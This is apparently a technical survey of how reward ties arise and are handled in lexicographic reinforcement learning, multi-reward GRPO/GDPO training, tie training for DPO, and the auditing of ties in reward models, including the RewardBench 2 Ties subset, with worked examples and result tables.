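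Skalse and colleagues prove that their method learns the right policy if, among other conditions, τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the true values of any two actions. Presumably this means the smallest nonzero gap, since otherwise the proof would exclude the ties that the second objective is meant to settle. Designers can't usually know this gap in advance. For any τ, however, the eventual loss on the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, this bound is 10.

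They also tested the method on tasks where the agent had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second. In a simulated road junction, all the algorithms they compared, lexicographic or not, incurred about the same collision cost as a random agent but still learned to earn more reward. The researchers describe this as failing gracefully. It also means that the lower-priority objective can shape behaviour when an agent can't make progress on safety, which designers may not want.

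### Thresholds that create ties on purpose

A threshold sets the point beyond which an objective counts as good enough. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define this by capping the value of every objective except the last at its threshold. If a traveller has to arrive within 30 minutes, journeys of 12 and 29 minutes tie, and the next objective, perhaps the fare, decides between them. The alternative is a slack, which is set relative to the best possible result, such as "at most 20% slower than the fastest route".

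Thresholds and slack are both hard to set. According to Tercan and Prabhu, the known guarantees for slack apply only when it is generally too small to express what users want. Li and Czarnecki's *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) adapts the threshold method to self-driving cars, but uses slack instead of fixed thresholds because those added bias. *LPPG-RL* (2025) criticises earlier methods for thresholds that designers have to retune to the scale of each reward. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also relies on hand-set values, and suggests checking that they exclude unwanted actions in key situations.

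Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, point out that confusing two nearly tied actions can be harmful when there are several objectives, because actions with nearly equal utility can have very different reward vectors, and a small error can determine whether an action appears to meet a threshold.

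The test task is a two-stage delivery between planets. At each stage, the agent can travel indirectly (safe but slow), directly (90% safe) or by teleport (85% safe and instant). It has to complete at least 88% of its missions and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. The best policy goes out directly and returns indirectly, with 90% success and an average time of 14.5. Reversing the order gives the same success rate but takes 19.9. The table shows the agents' final policies from 20 runs. In the modified version, the agent also loses a point when a mission fails.

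| Training | Direct, then indirect (best) | Indirect, then direct | Both indirect | Policies below 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, constant learning rate | 1 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| Original reward, falling learning rate | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Modified reward, constant learning rate | 10 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Modified reward, falling learning rate | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate over time removed most of the noise from the estimates, and all 20 runs then agreed under both rewards. Noise therefore explains why the runs had differed, but not the wrong choice under the original reward. On the return trip, the agent compares only the options in front of it and chooses direct travel, which meets the threshold there and is faster. It ignores the risk it took on the way out, so it can reach 88% overall only by going out indirectly. The modified reward records that earlier risk. But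 when the researchers added another state to the outward trip, none of the 20 runs found the best policy, even with the modified reward.

Vamplew and colleagues used a simulated submarine that trades treasure against time to isolate the effect of errors at a threshold. One policy collects treasure worth 18.5 but takes 14 steps, when the limit is 13. Overestimating every policy by 2.5 on both objectives moved this policy from eighth place to first. With a weighted sum, the same error did not change the ranking, because it raised every policy's value equally.

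### Ties made by summing rewards for language models

Developers often train language models with several rewards, for example one for a correct answer and one for staying within a length limit. They usually add these rewards together. A correct answer that is too long, (1, 0), and a wrong answer of acceptable length, (0, 1), then both score 1, and GRPO gives them the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for rewards on a continuous scale, GRPO can't distinguish any two reward vectors with the same weighted sum.

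With only two responses, GRPO keeps just the sign of the gap, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, introduce a method of the same name that normalises each reward within the group before adding the results:

advantage = Σ (reward k − group average of reward k) / (group standard deviation of reward k).

It then rescales the advantages across the whole batch. Totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41, a stronger signal than totals of 0 and 1 give.

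GDPO doesn't always give (1, 0) and (0, 1) different advantages. In a group that contains only those two responses, both still get 0. In other groups, the formula implies that the advantage of (1, 0) exceeds that of (0, 1) by 1/σ₁ − 1/σ₂, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. The response that earns the less variable reward therefore gets the higher advantage. Suppose that in a group of eight answers, four are correct and seven are short enough. The table uses the GDPO paper's version of the standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, and leaves out the batch rescaling.

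| Response | Number in group | Summed reward | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 3 | 2 | +1.21 | +1.29 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 | −0.72 | −1.54 |
| Wrong but short | 4 | 1 | −0.72 | −0.58 |

Here GDPO breaks the tie in favour of the wrong answers, because excessive length is the rarer fault in this group. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains models to act as caregivers, similarly objects that GDPO can give an unsafe response a positive advantage if its other rewards are high enough.

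Conditioning the easier reward on the harder one avoids this. Liu and colleagues tested a version in which only correct answers can earn the length reward. Wrong answers score 0, long correct ones 1 and short correct ones 2, so length breaks ties only among correct answers, as in a lexicographic ordering. The next table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME, a maths competition.

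| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO did better than GRPO with both versions of the reward. Conditioning raised accuracy further but also produced more long answers. Lowering the weight of the separate length reward was much less effective. A weight of 0.75 breaks the tie between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in favour of the correct answer, but behaviour hardly changed until the weight fell to 0.25. The researchers think models pursue whichever reward is easier to earn, so a tie-breaker in the score may not change what a model learns.

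Elsewhere the gains were smaller. In tool use, averaged over five runs, GDPO raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 7-billion-parameter model was slightly more accurate with GRPO on two of the five maths benchmarks. With three rewards for coding, programs from the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's had fewer bugs.

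Other developers have had mixed results. Ye and colleagues trained a model to caption images and found that going back to summed rewards lowered its score for accuracy and completeness from 52.0 to 38.0, below the 43.3 it had before training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports four failed attempts with variants of GDPO, although one also ran out of memory. It concludes that secondary rewards should depend on correctness.

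A priority rule can also fail because of its details. *EvoIdeator* (2026) rewards a language model's research ideas using a checklist of five primary and four secondary items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets; otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. By this formula, an idea that meets all five primary items scores 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary items scores 7. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds the most important objective on which a response falls short and uses a specialist model for that objective to correct it, instead of computing a combined score. A wrong answer and a long one would then receive different corrections even if their total rewards were equal.

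It isn't clear how much of GDPO's benefit comes from breaking ties. Liu and colleagues count how many different advantages each method can produce, which doesn't show how often responses tie in training. They also tested GRPO without division by the standard deviation. This version can produce slightly more distinct advantages than ordinary GRPO, but the model trained with it never formatted its answers correctly. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that other factors matter. Its method keeps the summed reward and changes only the divisor, which is the same for every response in a group, so responses with equal sums stay tied. The table shows average accuracy on four coding benchmarks.

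| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

GDPO clearly outperformed GRPO only at the largest size. CorrGRPO outperformed both at every size, even though it leaves responses with equal reward sums tied. In these tasks, how strongly each group of responses influenced training may have mattered more than whether responses within the group were tied.

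## Can training on equally good pairs reduce the divergence?

In small experiments with constructed data, training on pairs of equally good responses makes a model rely less on features that don't affect quality, and the model makes fewer mistakes when those features no longer correlate with quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call this method tie training. Developers add the pairs to ordinary preference data and record a randomly chosen response from each pair as the winner. The loss function stays the same. The pairs have to be true ties, so developers must find or build them on purpose.

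### Why random labels shrink a margin

Suppose a model has learned to favour length and gives the longer of two equally good responses a margin of m. Half of the coin flips name the longer response as the winner and half name the shorter one, so the average loss is

½ × [−log σ(m) − log σ(−m)].

| Margin for the longer response | Loss if the label favours it | Loss if the label favours the other | Average |
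|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.813 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 1.127 |

The average loss is lowest at a margin of zero. At a margin of 2, a label that agrees with the model raises the margin with a strength of 0.12, while a label that disagrees lowers it with a strength of 0.88. The two kinds of label are equally common, so training lowers the margin on average. The responses are alike in everything that affects quality, so the model can lower the margin only by giving less weight to the features that differ.

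The average effect disappears once the margin reaches zero. Developers could instead build pairs in which the better response is always shorter, which would reduce the weight on length faster. But they would have to know that length was the problem, and too many such pairs would bias the model against long responses.

The random labels balance only over many pairs. A large model that sees the same data several times might memorise the labels of individual pairs. Including every pair twice, with each response preferred once, would avoid this.

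In DPO, a zero margin doesn't mean that the policy writes the two responses equally often. DPO measures the margin relative to the reference policy:

margin = β × [log(π(A)/π(B)) − log(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))].

A margin of zero means the policy keeps the reference policy's odds, as it does under a KL penalty when rewards are equal. Training on ties can stop preference data from adding a spurious preference, but it doesn't remove one the model already had.

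### Where the weights settle

Moya and colleagues analyse a policy that scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. Some features are causal, meaning they determine quality, and the rest are spurious. For each comparison, let Δφ be the winner's features minus the loser's. Let μ be the average of Δφ, and let Σ be the matrix of average products of pairs of its entries. The vector θ holds the changes in the weights from the reference policy.

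Each comparison changes the weights in proportion to (1 − σ(margin)) × Δφ. When margins are small, 1 − σ(z) is about ½ − z/4, so the average change is proportional to μ/2 − βΣθ/4. Training settles where this is zero:

Σθ = (2/β)μ.

Take one causal feature, correctness, and one spurious feature, length. Suppose that β = 1, that each feature's average squared difference is 1, and that the average product of the two differences is 0.8. Winners lead by 0.1 on average in both features, so μ = (0.1, 0.1). The equations are

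θ_correct + 0.8 θ_length = 0.2

0.8 θ_correct + θ_length = 0.2,

and both weights come out at 0.111. The model relies on length as much as on correctness.

Now let ties make up 25% of the data. The two responses in each tie are equally correct but differ in length, with an average squared difference of 1. Random labels make the average difference zero, so the ties add nothing to μ and add only to the length entry of Σ:

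0.75 θ_correct + 0.6 θ_length = 0.15

0.6 θ_correct + θ_length = 0.15.

The weight on length falls to 0.058, and the weight on correctness rises to 0.154 because correctness now has to account for more of the difference between better and worse responses. The table covers other shares of ties and gives the average margin between better and worse responses, both in training and after the relationship between length and quality reverses.

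| Share of ties | Weight on correctness | Weight on length | Average margin in training | Average margin after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.022 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.132 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| 25% | 0.154 | 0.058 | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| 50% | 0.176 | 0.029 | 0.021 | 0.015 |

The training margins are almost the same in every row, so a developer who looked only at familiar data would see little difference between these models. After the reversal, the model trained without ties has no average preference for the better response.

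More comparisons of the original kind wouldn't help, because they would only give better estimates of the same μ and Σ. Consistent with this, Moya and colleagues prove that a model's shortfall under new conditions splits into a part that shrinks with more data and a part that doesn't. They also prove that training on ties reduces spurious weights. With several spurious features, the proof also assumes that the ties don't strengthen the overall push towards spurious features through their correlations with other features.

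In linear experiments with five causal and five spurious features, the distance between the causal weights and the values they would have had without the spurious features fell to about a fifth of the original. The theory also covers reward models, since their usual loss is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference policy.

### Is correlation enough to cause the problem?

Moya and colleagues prove that training "generically" gives spurious features some weight if those features are higher on average in winners or correlate with causal features. That is, the exceptions have probability zero for randomly chosen μ and Σ, but one of them is important.

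If winners' average lead in length in the example without ties is 0.08 instead of 0.1, then μ = (0.1, 0.08). The weight on correctness is then 0.2 and the weight on length is exactly zero, even though the correlation is as strong as before.

The Bradley-Terry model predicts these numbers for judges who care only about correctness. Suppose a judge prefers a response with probability σ(0.2 × its lead in correctness), which is about ½ + 0.05 × the lead. Winners then lead by 0.1 in correctness on average. They also lead by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 in length, because correct responses tend to be longer. Solving the equations separates the two effects and gives length zero weight.

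More generally, suppose judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and the policy or reward model can represent what they care about. With unlimited data and complete training, irrelevant features then get no weight, however strongly they correlate with relevant ones, as long as the features sometimes vary separately. This is not a coincidence, because the way judges choose links μ to Σ, but it can look like one if μ and Σ are treated as unrelated numbers.

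Moya and colleagues point out that their theory doesn't assume judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and depends only on the statistics of feature differences. That is a fair answer, because real judges may not follow the model. But it means that something besides correlation also has to go wrong.

Training may stop too early to remove the weight on length. If both weights in the example start at zero and follow the average gradient, the weight on length first rises to about 0.07, when the weight on correctness is about 0.12, and only then falls back towards zero. An appendix to the paper describes a similar pattern with simulated judges who followed the Bradley-Terry model and used only causal features. The spurious weights overshot and then drifted down, but after 15,000 steps they were still above the predicted values. The paper attributes this to margins that had grown too large for the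 approximation. Incomplete training could also explain it. At that run's settings, the approximation implies that a combination of features with an average squared difference of 0.2 would have moved only about 60% of the way to its final weight by then.

Two features may also never vary separately. In the paper's reward model experiment, the spurious feature always changed together with a causal feature whose true weight was 0.1. Any two weights that add up to 0.1 fit these comparisons equally well, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish between them. Gradient training that starts both weights at zero would give each feature a weight of 0.05. Adding a pair that differs only in the spurious feature determines both weights.

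A spurious feature can also contain information that the causal features lack. In the paper's neural network experiment, the causal features are noisy measurements of quality, while one spurious feature tracks quality with far less noise, so a model that predicts the training labels as well as possible should use it. Judges may also favour the spurious feature itself, for example by choosing longer answers, although the theory assumes that they don't.

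One linear result is harder to explain. The simulated judges again used only causal features, but when the spurious features changed sign after training, accuracy levelled off just below chance, even with 50,000 comparisons. Part of the reason may be that the run capped the total size of the weights, which can keep a model from reaching the true solution.

Ties can help in all of these situations because they are direct evidence that a feature shouldn't affect the choice. They also do no harm when there is no problem to correct. For example, with μ = (0.1, 0.08), adding 25% ties leaves the weights at 0.2 and zero.

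### Tests with a neural network and a language model

In the neural network experiment, Moya and colleagues mixed the causal and spurious features through a fixed random network, so the model they trained did not receive them as separate inputs. They then reversed the relationship between spurious features and quality. Ordinary training reached about 25% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, and stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. With 25% ties, accuracy rose to about 70%, but the benefit was small with little training data.

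The model still relied somewhat on spurious features. The gap in accuracy between pairs where those features agreed with quality and pairs where they disagreed fell from about 0.7 to 0.45. The 0.45 and the 70% come from separate sets of runs. If they described the same model on the same pairs, accuracy on the agreeing pairs would have to exceed 100%.

In the language model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct read descriptions of two invented hotels and chose one. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including street number, building age and lobby size, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in training.

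The researchers trained the model for one pass over 5,000 comparisons, with or without ties. In the informative ties, two hotels of nearly equal quality had opposite extremes of the seven irrelevant details, and which one looked better was random. In the less informative ties, the irrelevant details still followed the small difference in quality. Ties made up 30% of the data in both cases.

| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
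|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| Less informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| Informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The models trained with ties also saw more data, but this doesn't explain the whole gain. Both kinds of tie added the same amount of data, but the informative ones worked better under reversal.

A model could get the 87% result while still using the irrelevant details. Suppose it gives quality a weight of 3 and the irrelevant details a weight of 1. If the details always run exactly opposite to quality, they subtract 1, and the model still picks the better hotel every time with a net weight of 2. If the details vary at random, they sometimes outweigh a small difference in quality. Removing the correlation can therefore cause more errors than reversing it, as happened here with informative ties. On the test without correlation, the results for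 the two kinds of tie differed by only one percentage point.

In separate runs, the researchers varied the share of ties and repeated each setting with five seeds. Accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% with no ties to 86.4% when half of the data were ties, and the first 10% of ties produced about half of the gain. Ties also made models from different seeds perform more alike under the shift, reducing the standard deviation across seeds from 2.9 to 0.9 percentage points.

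### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie teaches the model nothing if the model already gives both responses the same score. *Selective Tie Learning*, published in October 2026 by several of the same researchers, uses this fact to choose which ties to add. The method first trains a model on ordinary comparisons, then measures the margin between that model's scores for the two responses in each candidate tie. It keeps the ties with the largest margins, whichever response scores higher.

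For the simple policy with weighted features, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to

m × tanh(m/2).

The tanh factor is how strongly the tie changes the weights. The other factor, m, appears because a tie with a large margin is also more likely to differ in the features that the model relies on most. The formula predicts that a tie with a margin of 4 will help about 31 times as much as a tie with a margin of 0.5. It assumes that the spurious differences in the ties follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of correlations as in the preference data. It also gives only the average effect, and a few ties made the model rely slightly more on spurious features. A method that estimates each tie's effect from gradients takes more compute and usually gave similar results.

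The main test used a new version of the hotel task, with the same small Llama model and three seeds. The researchers built each tie by copying the better hotel's description and replacing its seven irrelevant details with those of another hotel. The table shows accuracy when the correlation is reversed or removed. The last column is the average squared margin on held-out ties.

| Ties added to 5,000 comparisons | Correlation reversed | Correlation removed | Squared margin on held-out ties |
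|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 73.4% | 27.4 |
| 500 chosen at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 5.1 |
| 500 with the largest margins | 92.1% | 92.9% | 1.4 |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 0.5 |

Training on 500 ties chosen by margin was almost as useful as training on the whole set of 2,000. When the correlation was reversed, 300 ties chosen this way worked better than 750 random ones. Accuracy was also high when the correlation was removed, so the model is unlikely to have simply learned to prefer hotels that look worse.

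A second task used real text from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe responses. The researchers inserted small blue diamond emojis into pairs of responses, usually more of them in the safe response. Each tie paired a safe response with the same response without its emojis. With 500 ties, accuracy under reversal was 68.4% when they chose the ties by margin and 59.3% when they chose them at random. Adding all 2,000 ties lowered accuracy on familiar data from 96.1% to 92.6%. Some loss is expected because the number of emojis did help predict the winner in training.

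The researchers also repeated both tasks with Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, using only one seed. On the hotel task, training on 500 chosen ties gave 62.6% under reversal, while training on 500 random ties gave 27.2%. Training on the full set gave about 82%, which was lower than the full-set result for the smaller Llama model.

### Margins on known ties as a measurement

The last column of the hotel table can be useful even to developers who don't use tie training. If two responses are known to be equally good, any margin between them is an error, and its size shows how strongly the model reacts to the differences between them. The margins are squared so that positive and negative ones don't cancel out. The model trained without ties has a value of 27.4, which corresponds to a typical margin of 5.2, or a 99.5% preference for one of two equally good hotels. With 500 chosen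 ties, the typical margin was 1.2, or a 76% preference.

This measure doesn't always agree with accuracy. In another version of the hotel experiment, the researchers continued training the model that had already learned from ordinary comparisons, instead of starting again. With all 2,000 ties, accuracy without the correlation rose from 73.4% to 86.9%, but the average squared margin on known ties also rose, from 27.4 to 32.8. This may be because all the margins grew. Doubling every margin would leave the ranking of every pair unchanged but quadruple the average squared margin. Comparing margins on known ties with the same model's margins on ordinary pairs would be more informative.

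### Why tied pairs can also make DPO worse

These results seem to conflict with the 2024 experiments by Chen and colleagues, in which adding near-tied pairs to ordinary DPO worsened translation and summarisation. One difference is that Chen and colleagues measured performance on the training task, while in the tie training experiments the gains were largest after a distribution shift, and performance on familiar data sometimes fell slightly.

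The pairs were also different because Chen and colleagues relied on automatic scores. Two translations can score alike because one is more fluent and the other more faithful, so they may differ a great deal in features that matter. The next table uses the earlier example with correctness and length, where μ = (0.1, 0.1), and shows what happens when 25% of the data are randomly labelled pairs of different kinds.

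| What differs within the added pairs | Weight on correctness | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| No pairs added | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Length only | 0.154 | 0.058 |
| Length, and correctness slightly | 0.145 | 0.063 |
| Length and correctness equally | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| Correctness only | 0.058 | 0.154 |

In the third row, the average squared difference in correctness is a tenth of that in length, and these near-ties still work nearly as well as exact ties. Moya and colleagues found the same in their linear experiments with near-ties. When the pairs differ equally in both features, random labels shrink both weights, so the model learns less from its data without becoming less dependent on length. This may be part of what went wrong in translation and summarisation. Chen and colleagues also found that tied pairs kept the policy closer to the reference policy, as a general shrinking of the weights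 would.

The last row shows the effect of false ties. If a developer took two patches that pass the same tests and labelled them at random, training would reduce the weight on whatever makes the general patch better. Before using a pair for tie training, the developer therefore needs some reason beyond equal rewards to believe that the two responses are equally good.

The same requirement applies to DPO-RK and DPO-D, the versions of DPO that Chen and colleagues built on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. A pair labelled as tied adds −log P(tie) to the loss. The table compares this with the average loss from random labels, with settings that make equally good responses tie half the time.

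| Margin | Random labels in ordinary DPO | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.813 | 0.879 | 0.755 |
| 2 | 1.127 | 1.404 | 0.933 |

All three losses are lowest at a margin of zero, so each method trains the model to score tied responses equally. With an explicit tie label, developers don't have to pick a winner at random, and the model can't memorise a false winner. TODO (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization) also adds ties as a third outcome. Tie training works with existing DPO code.

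### Finding pairs that really are equal

Moya and colleagues don't offer an automatic way to find ties in natural data. If developers know which feature causes the problem, they can change it directly, for example by removing emojis. If they only suspect certain features, such as length, style or formatting, they can rewrite responses to vary each one while keeping the content the same. They don't have to identify every spurious feature, but a tie reduces the weight on a feature only if the two responses differ in it. In the language model experiments, the researchers knew the spurious features and controlled them.

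RRM, an earlier method for training reward models, is easier to apply because developers don't need to know which features are spurious. It takes a pair of answers from elsewhere in the dataset and treats them as equally good replies to the current prompt. But *Selective Tie Learning* notes that such answers usually differ in content as well as in spurious features, so its theory doesn't apply to them.

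Human or AI judges could also mark ties, but critics of tie training have objected that judges may see only how good a response appears. Suppose quick judgements of a response have a correlation of 0.8 with its real quality, and careful reviews have a correlation of 0.95. A model trained on quick judgements will learn to produce responses that look good at a glance. Developers can't observe real quality, so they can at best collect pairs that tie under careful review. The researchers accept that such ties can't make a model better than the careful review, but reply that the ties can still reduce its reliance on features that impress only a hurried judge.

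Suppose careful reviewers score a response by its quality plus half of its confidence of tone. If they consider two responses tied and one is a point more confident, that response must be half a point lower in quality. To give this pair a margin of zero, the model has to weight confidence half as much as quality. Training on ties would therefore teach the model the reviewers' bias, though it could still remove a stronger preference for confidence that the model had picked up from quick judgements.

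Developers could instead ask careful judges which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better. If the judges were right, their labels would contain a little more information than coin flips. But small biases, such as a habit of choosing the longer response, have the most influence when the responses barely differ in quality, and random labels avoid these biases.

Neither paper tests tie training with ties that people have judged. In the hotel tasks, a formula sets each hotel's quality, and in the emoji task, the two tied responses have the same words.

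## Can ties be found and audited before deployment?

Developers can find many ties before deployment by comparing scores. Telling whether two tied responses are equally good is harder, because it takes information the reward doesn't contain. If they aren't equally good, predicting whether the tie will cause harm is harder still, because the harm also depends on conditions the system has not yet met.

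### Finding ties

With pass-or-fail rewards and whole-number ratings, developers can count the pairs with equal scores. Near-ties need a statistical test, but an ordinary significance test is unsuitable because it can only show that a margin differs from zero. A non-significant result doesn't establish a tie, since the data may be too noisy to reveal a difference.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring evidence that a pair is tied. The auditor first chooses a band of margins too small to matter, then calls a pair tied only if the whole confidence interval for its margin lies inside the band. Suppose the band runs from −0.2 to 0.2, which corresponds to a 45% to 55% preference in the Bradley-Terry model. The first two pairs in the table, about a running routine and *Oliver Twist*, were scored by ten reward models. The other two are invented. With ten models, the 90%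 confidence interval is the average margin plus or minus 1.83 × (standard deviation) / √10.

| Pair | Average margin | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running routine | 0.003 | 0.22 | −0.12 to 0.13 | Tied |
| *Oliver Twist* | 0.0 | 0.36 | −0.21 to 0.21 | Undecided |
| Invented pair 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | Tied |
| Invented pair 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 to 0.67 | Different |

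The *Oliver Twist* pair has an average margin of zero, but its scores vary too much to rule out a true margin of more than 0.2. The first invented pair almost certainly has a nonzero margin, but it is too small to count.

The interval describes the average over many possible reward models, but training normally uses one. About a third of individual reward models would give the running pair a margin outside the band. A developer who has chosen a reward model can measure its margin directly, and the test then shows whether that margin would likely persist after retraining.

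The band's width should depend on how strongly training acts on the reward. Under a KL penalty of strength β, a reward margin of m multiplies the odds between two responses by e^(m/β). That factor stays below 1.5 only if the margin is below about 0.4β, which is 0.04 when β = 0.1 and 0.004 when β = 0.01. If margins vary across reward models with a standard deviation of 0.22, an auditor would need at least 82 reward models to establish a tie within 0.04, and more than 8,000 to establish one within 0.004. No practical test can therefore show that a near-tie will stay neutral in a strongly optimised policy.

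Repeated scores may become easier to get. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network, attached to a frozen language model, that turns random noise into a score, so each draw for the same response gives a different value. The scores tend to form more separate clusters when human annotators disagree more. An auditor could use these draws to spot responses that tie only on average. If one response always scores 0.5 and another scores 0 or 1 with equal odds, their means are the same, but people probably disagree about the second. But all the draws come from one trained network, so more draws narrow the confidence interval without correcting the network's errors.

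An audit doesn't have to cover every pair. A tie between two poor responses matters little if training makes both rare, so it makes sense to start with the highest-scoring responses that the policy actually writes.

### Telling true ties from false ones

A second judge can often distinguish between responses that the reward scores equally. Suppose one response is actually better in 30% of these ties, and the judge prefers it in 60% of those cases but also prefers one response in 10% of the true ties.

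| Evidence | Chance that the tie is false |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Judge prefers one response | 72% |
| Judge rates them equal | 16% |
| Two independent judges rate them equal | 8% |

Equal ratings from one judge leave a good deal of doubt. A second judge reduces that doubt only if the two make different mistakes. If the second always repeats the first's verdict, the chance stays at 16%.

Judges from different model families are preferable. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), reward models ranked eight language models' answers to 977 prompts and tended to rank answers from their own base model's family slightly higher than other reward models did. A judge related to both the policy and the reward model could easily share this preference.

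A judge can also be overconfident. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. When it gave code answers estimates above 0.9, they were correct only about three quarters of the time. At that rate, if the judge gave two patches estimates above 0.9 and its errors were independent, both would be correct only 56% of the time. Adjusting the estimates with 100 labelled code answers reduced the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy from 14.2 to 9.0 percentage points.

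Extra tests give more direct evidence where responses can be run. Auditors can compare two programs on new inputs even without knowing the right output, because any difference in the outputs shows that the programs aren't interchangeable. If the programs differ on 40% of inputs, six random inputs have a 95% chance of revealing a difference. If they differ on 1%, the same chance requires 299 inputs. Someone still has to decide whether the difference matters, and in Rajan's audit of real patches more than half of the relevant differences were harmless. The method also misses any fault that both programs share.

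Auditors can also make their own pairs by editing a response. Changing only spurious features creates a true tie, as the emoji edits in *Selective Tie Learning* do. An auditor could create a pair that should not tie by changing the substance of a response, for example by breaking the general patch for one kind of input or deleting the advice to seek urgent care from a medical answer.

| What the edit changes | The score changes | The score stays the same |
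|---|---|---|
| Only something irrelevant | The reward responds to a spurious feature | The reward handles this true tie correctly |
| Something that matters | The reward detects the difference | The reward creates a false tie |

This reveals blind spots without a judge, but only for differences the auditor thinks of. Edits can also change more than intended. For example, removing a paragraph to shorten an answer may also remove a useful caveat.

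### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has the best-known test of how reward models handle true ties. The 102 prompts in its Ties subset, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, each have several correct answers. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand with help from AI models, generated correct and incorrect answers by varying the instructions to a language model, and checked the answers themselves.

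The score combines two conditions. Every correct answer has to score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups has to be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Measuring the gap from the lowest correct answer to the highest incorrect one, the second condition is

lowest correct − highest incorrect > highest correct − lowest correct.

The table applies both conditions to three invented reward models, with two correct colours and one incorrect one.

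| Reward model | Red | Green | Brown | Gap | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | Meets both conditions |
| B | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Meets only the first |
| C | 5.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | 4.2 | Meets neither |

Malik and colleagues want the incentive to answer correctly to be stronger than any incentive to give one particular correct answer. Their rule doesn't require the spread to be small in absolute terms. Multiplying all of model A's scores by ten would leave its result unchanged but raise its preference for red over green from 60% to 98%. Even with the original scores, training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of red over green by about 55. A reward model can therefore get a perfect score on this test and still lead a policy to give the same answer almost every time.

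The models that do best overall aren't always the best on ties, as these results from Malik and colleagues show.

| Model | Average over all six subsets | Ties |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit (Llama 3.1 70B) | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| PGRM | 80.0 | 88.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

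With only 102 prompts, differences of a few points may be due to chance. If the score behaved like a simple pass rate, a result of 85 would have a margin of error of about seven points.

Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, and the same preference data led to very different scores on ties depending on the starting model. The best reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.1, the best built on its instruction-tuned version scored 76.4, and the best built on the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B scored 87.6. Training length also mattered, as a Qwen-based model trained on one preference dataset scored 47.5 after one pass and 62.4 after two. These results suggest that ordinary preference data do little to determine how a reward model treats equally good answers.

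Newer papers add little about ties. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports overall RewardBench 2 scores, including the same 84.1 for the Skywork model, but no separate score for ties. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) leave out the ties subset because their methods assume a single best answer. The models in the table date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current judges can do.

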